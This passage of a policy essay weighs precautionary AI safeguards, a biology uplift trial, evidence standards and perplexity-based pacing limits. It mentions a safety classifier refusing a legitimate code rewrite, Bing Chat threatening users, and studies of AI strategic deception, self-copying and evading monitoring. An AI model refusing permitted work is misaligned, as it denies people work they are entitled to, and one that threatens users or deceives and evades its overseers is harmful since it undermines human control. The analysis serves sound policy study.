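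Anthropic used a threshold of this kind when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It could no longer clearly rule out that the model was over the threshold, as it had for earlier models, though it had not established that the model was over it. In one of its tests, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with ordinary internet access scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic added classifiers, programs that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones, and strengthened its protection against theft of the model. It called these steps precautionary and provisional.

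OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the system as though it could. One automated monitor picked out conversations about biology, and a second checked whether the answers were dangerous.

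Both companies still released their products. The safeguards covered a narrow set of topics, so C was fairly small, which makes it easier to justify acting on a low probability. Neither decision shows what a developer would do if withholding the product were the only adequate safeguard.

By 2026, the question at Anthropic had become whether its models had crossed a higher threshold. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treated that model as having reached the company's lower threshold, which covers non-novel chemical and biological weapons. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel ones. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that tests for this would catch a sudden change in advance.

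That doubt is about how often the tests would miss a dangerous model. If they would detect a sudden change only 30% of the time, with the same false-alarm rate as before, a negative result lowers a 10% chance that the model is dangerous to 8%. Anthropic could then be right about Mythos 5.2 and still have little protection against a jump in the next model. The lower threshold's safeguards would help a little, since some of them also work against people seeking novel weapons. The developer could also keep testing after release, when it can see what skilled users get the model to do.

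### A trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on biology comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, each participant had up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions to work on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The final product was a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Nobody taught the participants how to do the work, and the staff who judged the samples did not know who had used AI.

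The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it to about 2.6 times what it would be without AI.

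Other measures favoured AI slightly. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a single model and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They estimated an 85.5% chance that it helps at all. Both "no significant difference" and "probably some help" describe this trial fairly, but a developer needs the second to calculate expected harm.

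Hong and colleagues planned their trial for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the actual rates were far lower, which left the trial too small. At those lower rates, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Suppose a regulator had thought there was a 20% chance that AI doubled a novice's odds, and that otherwise it made no difference. A trial like this misses a doubling 64% of the time. If AI makes no difference, the trial correctly finds no effect 95% of the time at the usual 5% significance level. The null result should therefore lower the regulator's estimate only from 20% to 14%. If the regulator had instead thought there was a 20% chance of a tripling, the estimate should fall to about 7%.

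Both figures are well above the 2% at which the safeguard in the earlier example breaks even, so the null result would not justify dropping it. The result would be a good reason not to adopt a safeguard that breaks even at 20%. It is also good evidence against the claim that AI had already made this work easy for beginners in 2025, since more than nine in ten beginners who had its help failed.

The trial is relevant to Anthropic's May 2025 precaution because it included Claude Opus 4, and the researchers had arranged for access without safety classifiers. Opus 4 had helped people a great deal with written plans, but the same generation of models helped much less in the lab. Participants often got wrong genetic sequences from the models and could not tell they were wrong, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. Anthropic may therefore have overestimated the danger,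 but it didn't have this evidence at the time, and the trial would not have ruled the danger out.

The result is weaker evidence about 2026, because even the newest model in the trial was 15 months old when Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.2. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst case, because models, tools and users' skill improve. The trial also didn't test trained scientists, who can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. In one respect the trial was easier than a real attack, because participants started with an equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members benefit from a reassuring result, helped pay for the study, but the researchers had registered the main measure in advance and the Forum had no authority over the design.

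### How much evidence to require

A developer can usually add a safeguard and later withdraw it more easily than a regulator can, so governments face a harder version of the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting too early and acting too late. Xavier would write conditional rules in advance, so that stricter access limits or an independent review begin automatically when a stated ability or pattern of incidents appears.

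Several prominent people want strong evidence before governments impose new rules on developers. When Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he said the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to keep to existing rules until they understand the marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of disaster from human-level AI are not meaningful, because there are no past cases to calibrate them against.

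Casado is right that marginal risk is what to measure. L in the formula should include only the harm that the model adds, and a biology safeguard is worth little if a textbook gives the same help. But Hong and colleagues tried to measure marginal risk, and after eight weeks with 153 people they still could not rule out a doubling. A government that waits to understand marginal risk fully is in effect choosing to act only once a danger has been proven.

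Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is harder to answer, since the break-even rule needs a probability. It doesn't need an exact one. The regulator only has to judge whether the probability is above or below the break-even point, and declining to act also involves that judgement. But when honest estimates range from far below the break-even point to far above it, the rule gives no answer, and the regulator has to use one of the rules for disputed probabilities.

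Casper and colleagues object that the available evidence is biased because companies control much of it. For example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, and the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause. They also point out that a cancer doctor told the US Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Industries have used that demand to delay rules for decades. This history is a reason to ask who benefits from a demand for more evidence, but it doesn't show that any particular demand is made in bad faith. Casper and colleagues ask that question about the article by Bommasani's group, noting that five of its seventeen authors had company ties it did not originally disclose.

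They propose 15 regulatory goals meant to bring evidence to light, and find that none of the governments they examined, from Brazil to the United States, has come close to pursuing them all. The break-even rule supports starting with these goals. If a duty to document and disclose tests costs a tenth as much as the safeguard in the example and prevents a fifth as much harm, it breaks even at a probability of 1%, compared with 2% for the safeguard. This calculation leaves out the duty's main benefit, which is better information for the next decision.

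Some evidence about dangerous abilities may never be available. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of whether AI systems might escape their developers' control. It covered eight properties, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy themselves, and rated the overall evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible". None of the studies was realistic enough to support a stronger finding that a property was present. The evidence is weak partly because a fully realistic test of the most dangerous properties might be irresponsible to run. The paper concludes that regulators should not hold every kind of risk to the same standard of evidence.

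That is a sound argument against waiting for proof that nobody can safely produce. But it also makes an ability hard to rule out, because a developer can't show that it is absent without a realistic test. A safeguard that stays until someone proves the model harmless might stay for good. A regulator that puts the burden of proof on developers should therefore state beforehand which results would be enough to lift it. The virus trial suggests one way to do this, since a harmless stand-in can test many of the same skills.

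### The costs of false alarms

Safeguards can block legitimate work, and this loss is easy to leave out of C. *Fable is not a useful model* (Patro, 2026) describes an attempt to use Anthropic's Fable, the version of Mythos with stronger safeguards, to rewrite a program in another programming language. Patro maintains the program, which measures gene activity and is widely used in research. Fable's classifier rejected the request at once and offered an older model, Opus 4.8. The loss was limited, because Patro had done similar rewrites with Opus models. But this was only a programming task, and researchers who need the better model lose more. In November, Turner (2026) still expected anyone doing real biology with the newest version to run into its safeguards (*Do something interesting with Fable 5.2*).

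False alarms outnumber real ones because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose 100 of every million biology requests are dangerous, and a classifier blocks 95% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It stops 95 dangerous requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones, or about 105 legitimate requests for each dangerous one. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm prevented. Preventing a real attack would justify delaying 105 researchers by an hour each, but most dangerous requests would not have led to an attack.

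A developer that raises too many alarms also loses credibility. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared misuse. It released the model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse, and sceptics have cited the episode in response to later warnings. If half of the people who should act on a warning ignore it, e falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the break-even probability doubles to 4%. However, a lack of harm doesn't show that a precaution was unnecessary, because the precaution may have prevented the harm. A developer can protect its reputation somewhat by stating its probability at the time, since 19 out of 20 warnings of a 5% chance should be followed by no harm.

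Safeguards that restrict access also give power to whoever controls that access. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable's release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Patro reports that the government lifted the controls after a couple of weeks of negotiation. *A Eulogy for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Olang', 2026), an angry satire from Nairobi, complains that the order gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply and never fully explained why.

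Olang' had no vote in the United States and no means of appeal. The people who order such a restriction lose little from it themselves, so they have a reason to underestimate C. Publishing the reasons for a restriction, setting an end date and allowing appeals would make the power harder to misuse. Some of the reasons may have to stay secret, but an independent body could still review them.

### Limits tied to an aggregate measure

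Every decision so far has required someone to establish what a particular model can do. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested an additional approach based on perplexity, a general measure of how well a model predicts text. In the first stage of its training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text. Perplexity measures how well it does so on text it has not seen:

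perplexity = exp(−average of ln q)

Here q is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four tokens. Lower is better. (The part in brackets is the pretraining loss, and researchers use the two measures interchangeably.)

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's figures and proposed perplexity as a basis for shared safety standards. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would cross each limit only after reaching a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. This approach is attractive because nobody has to prove that a model can build a weapon or break into a bank. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that perplexity has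 also kept tracking progress while benchmarks became obsolete.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own curve in response. But his *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) argues that a perplexity limit has three drawbacks. The most serious is that it ignores the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing tasks well. A Chinese news report on the reply, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a perplexity limit would have stopped the weaker model first.

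OpenAI's graph supports the objection. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, observes that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025. Pretraining has improved quickly since then, so the same limit would restrain much more today.

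Kaplan's second objection is that developers could raise a model's perplexity without making the model weaker. For example, a developer could train a model to put half of its probability on a meaningless extra token. This would halve every q and double the perplexity, but anyone could remove the token afterwards and recover the original model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) says that outside auditors with access to the training methods would probably notice blatant tricks, but that it may be unclear whether subtler changes count as cheating.

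The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to give models aims that nobody intended. Anthropic has thousands of environments for such training, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. This admission makes the concern more believable because it reflects badly on the company, although Anthropic competes with OpenAI and might prefer a limit that suits its own methods.

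A limit could also lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, and could use them all at once when it ended or someone broke it. Organisations defending against AI would then have less warning than under steady progress. Larsen and colleagues acknowledge this danger but still support the proposal, because time gained now may be worth more than time lost later. They would prefer a version that also slows the search for better methods.

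Kaplan would track three things besides pretraining loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds figures on how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power, and promises access for outside evaluators. A developer could stop at whichever limit it reached first, so that it couldn't get around a pretraining limit by doing more reinforcement learning. But overall capability is harder to measure than perplexity because measuring it requires the kind of benchmark that keeps saturating.

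None of these measures can replace tests for specific dangers. Pachocki concedes that perplexity is detached from evaluations that people can act on, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph. A regulator could still use a perplexity limit to decide when a developer must pause and run those tests. Someone independent would have to check the figures, and Larsen and colleagues point out that Pachocki doesn't propose anyone to do it.
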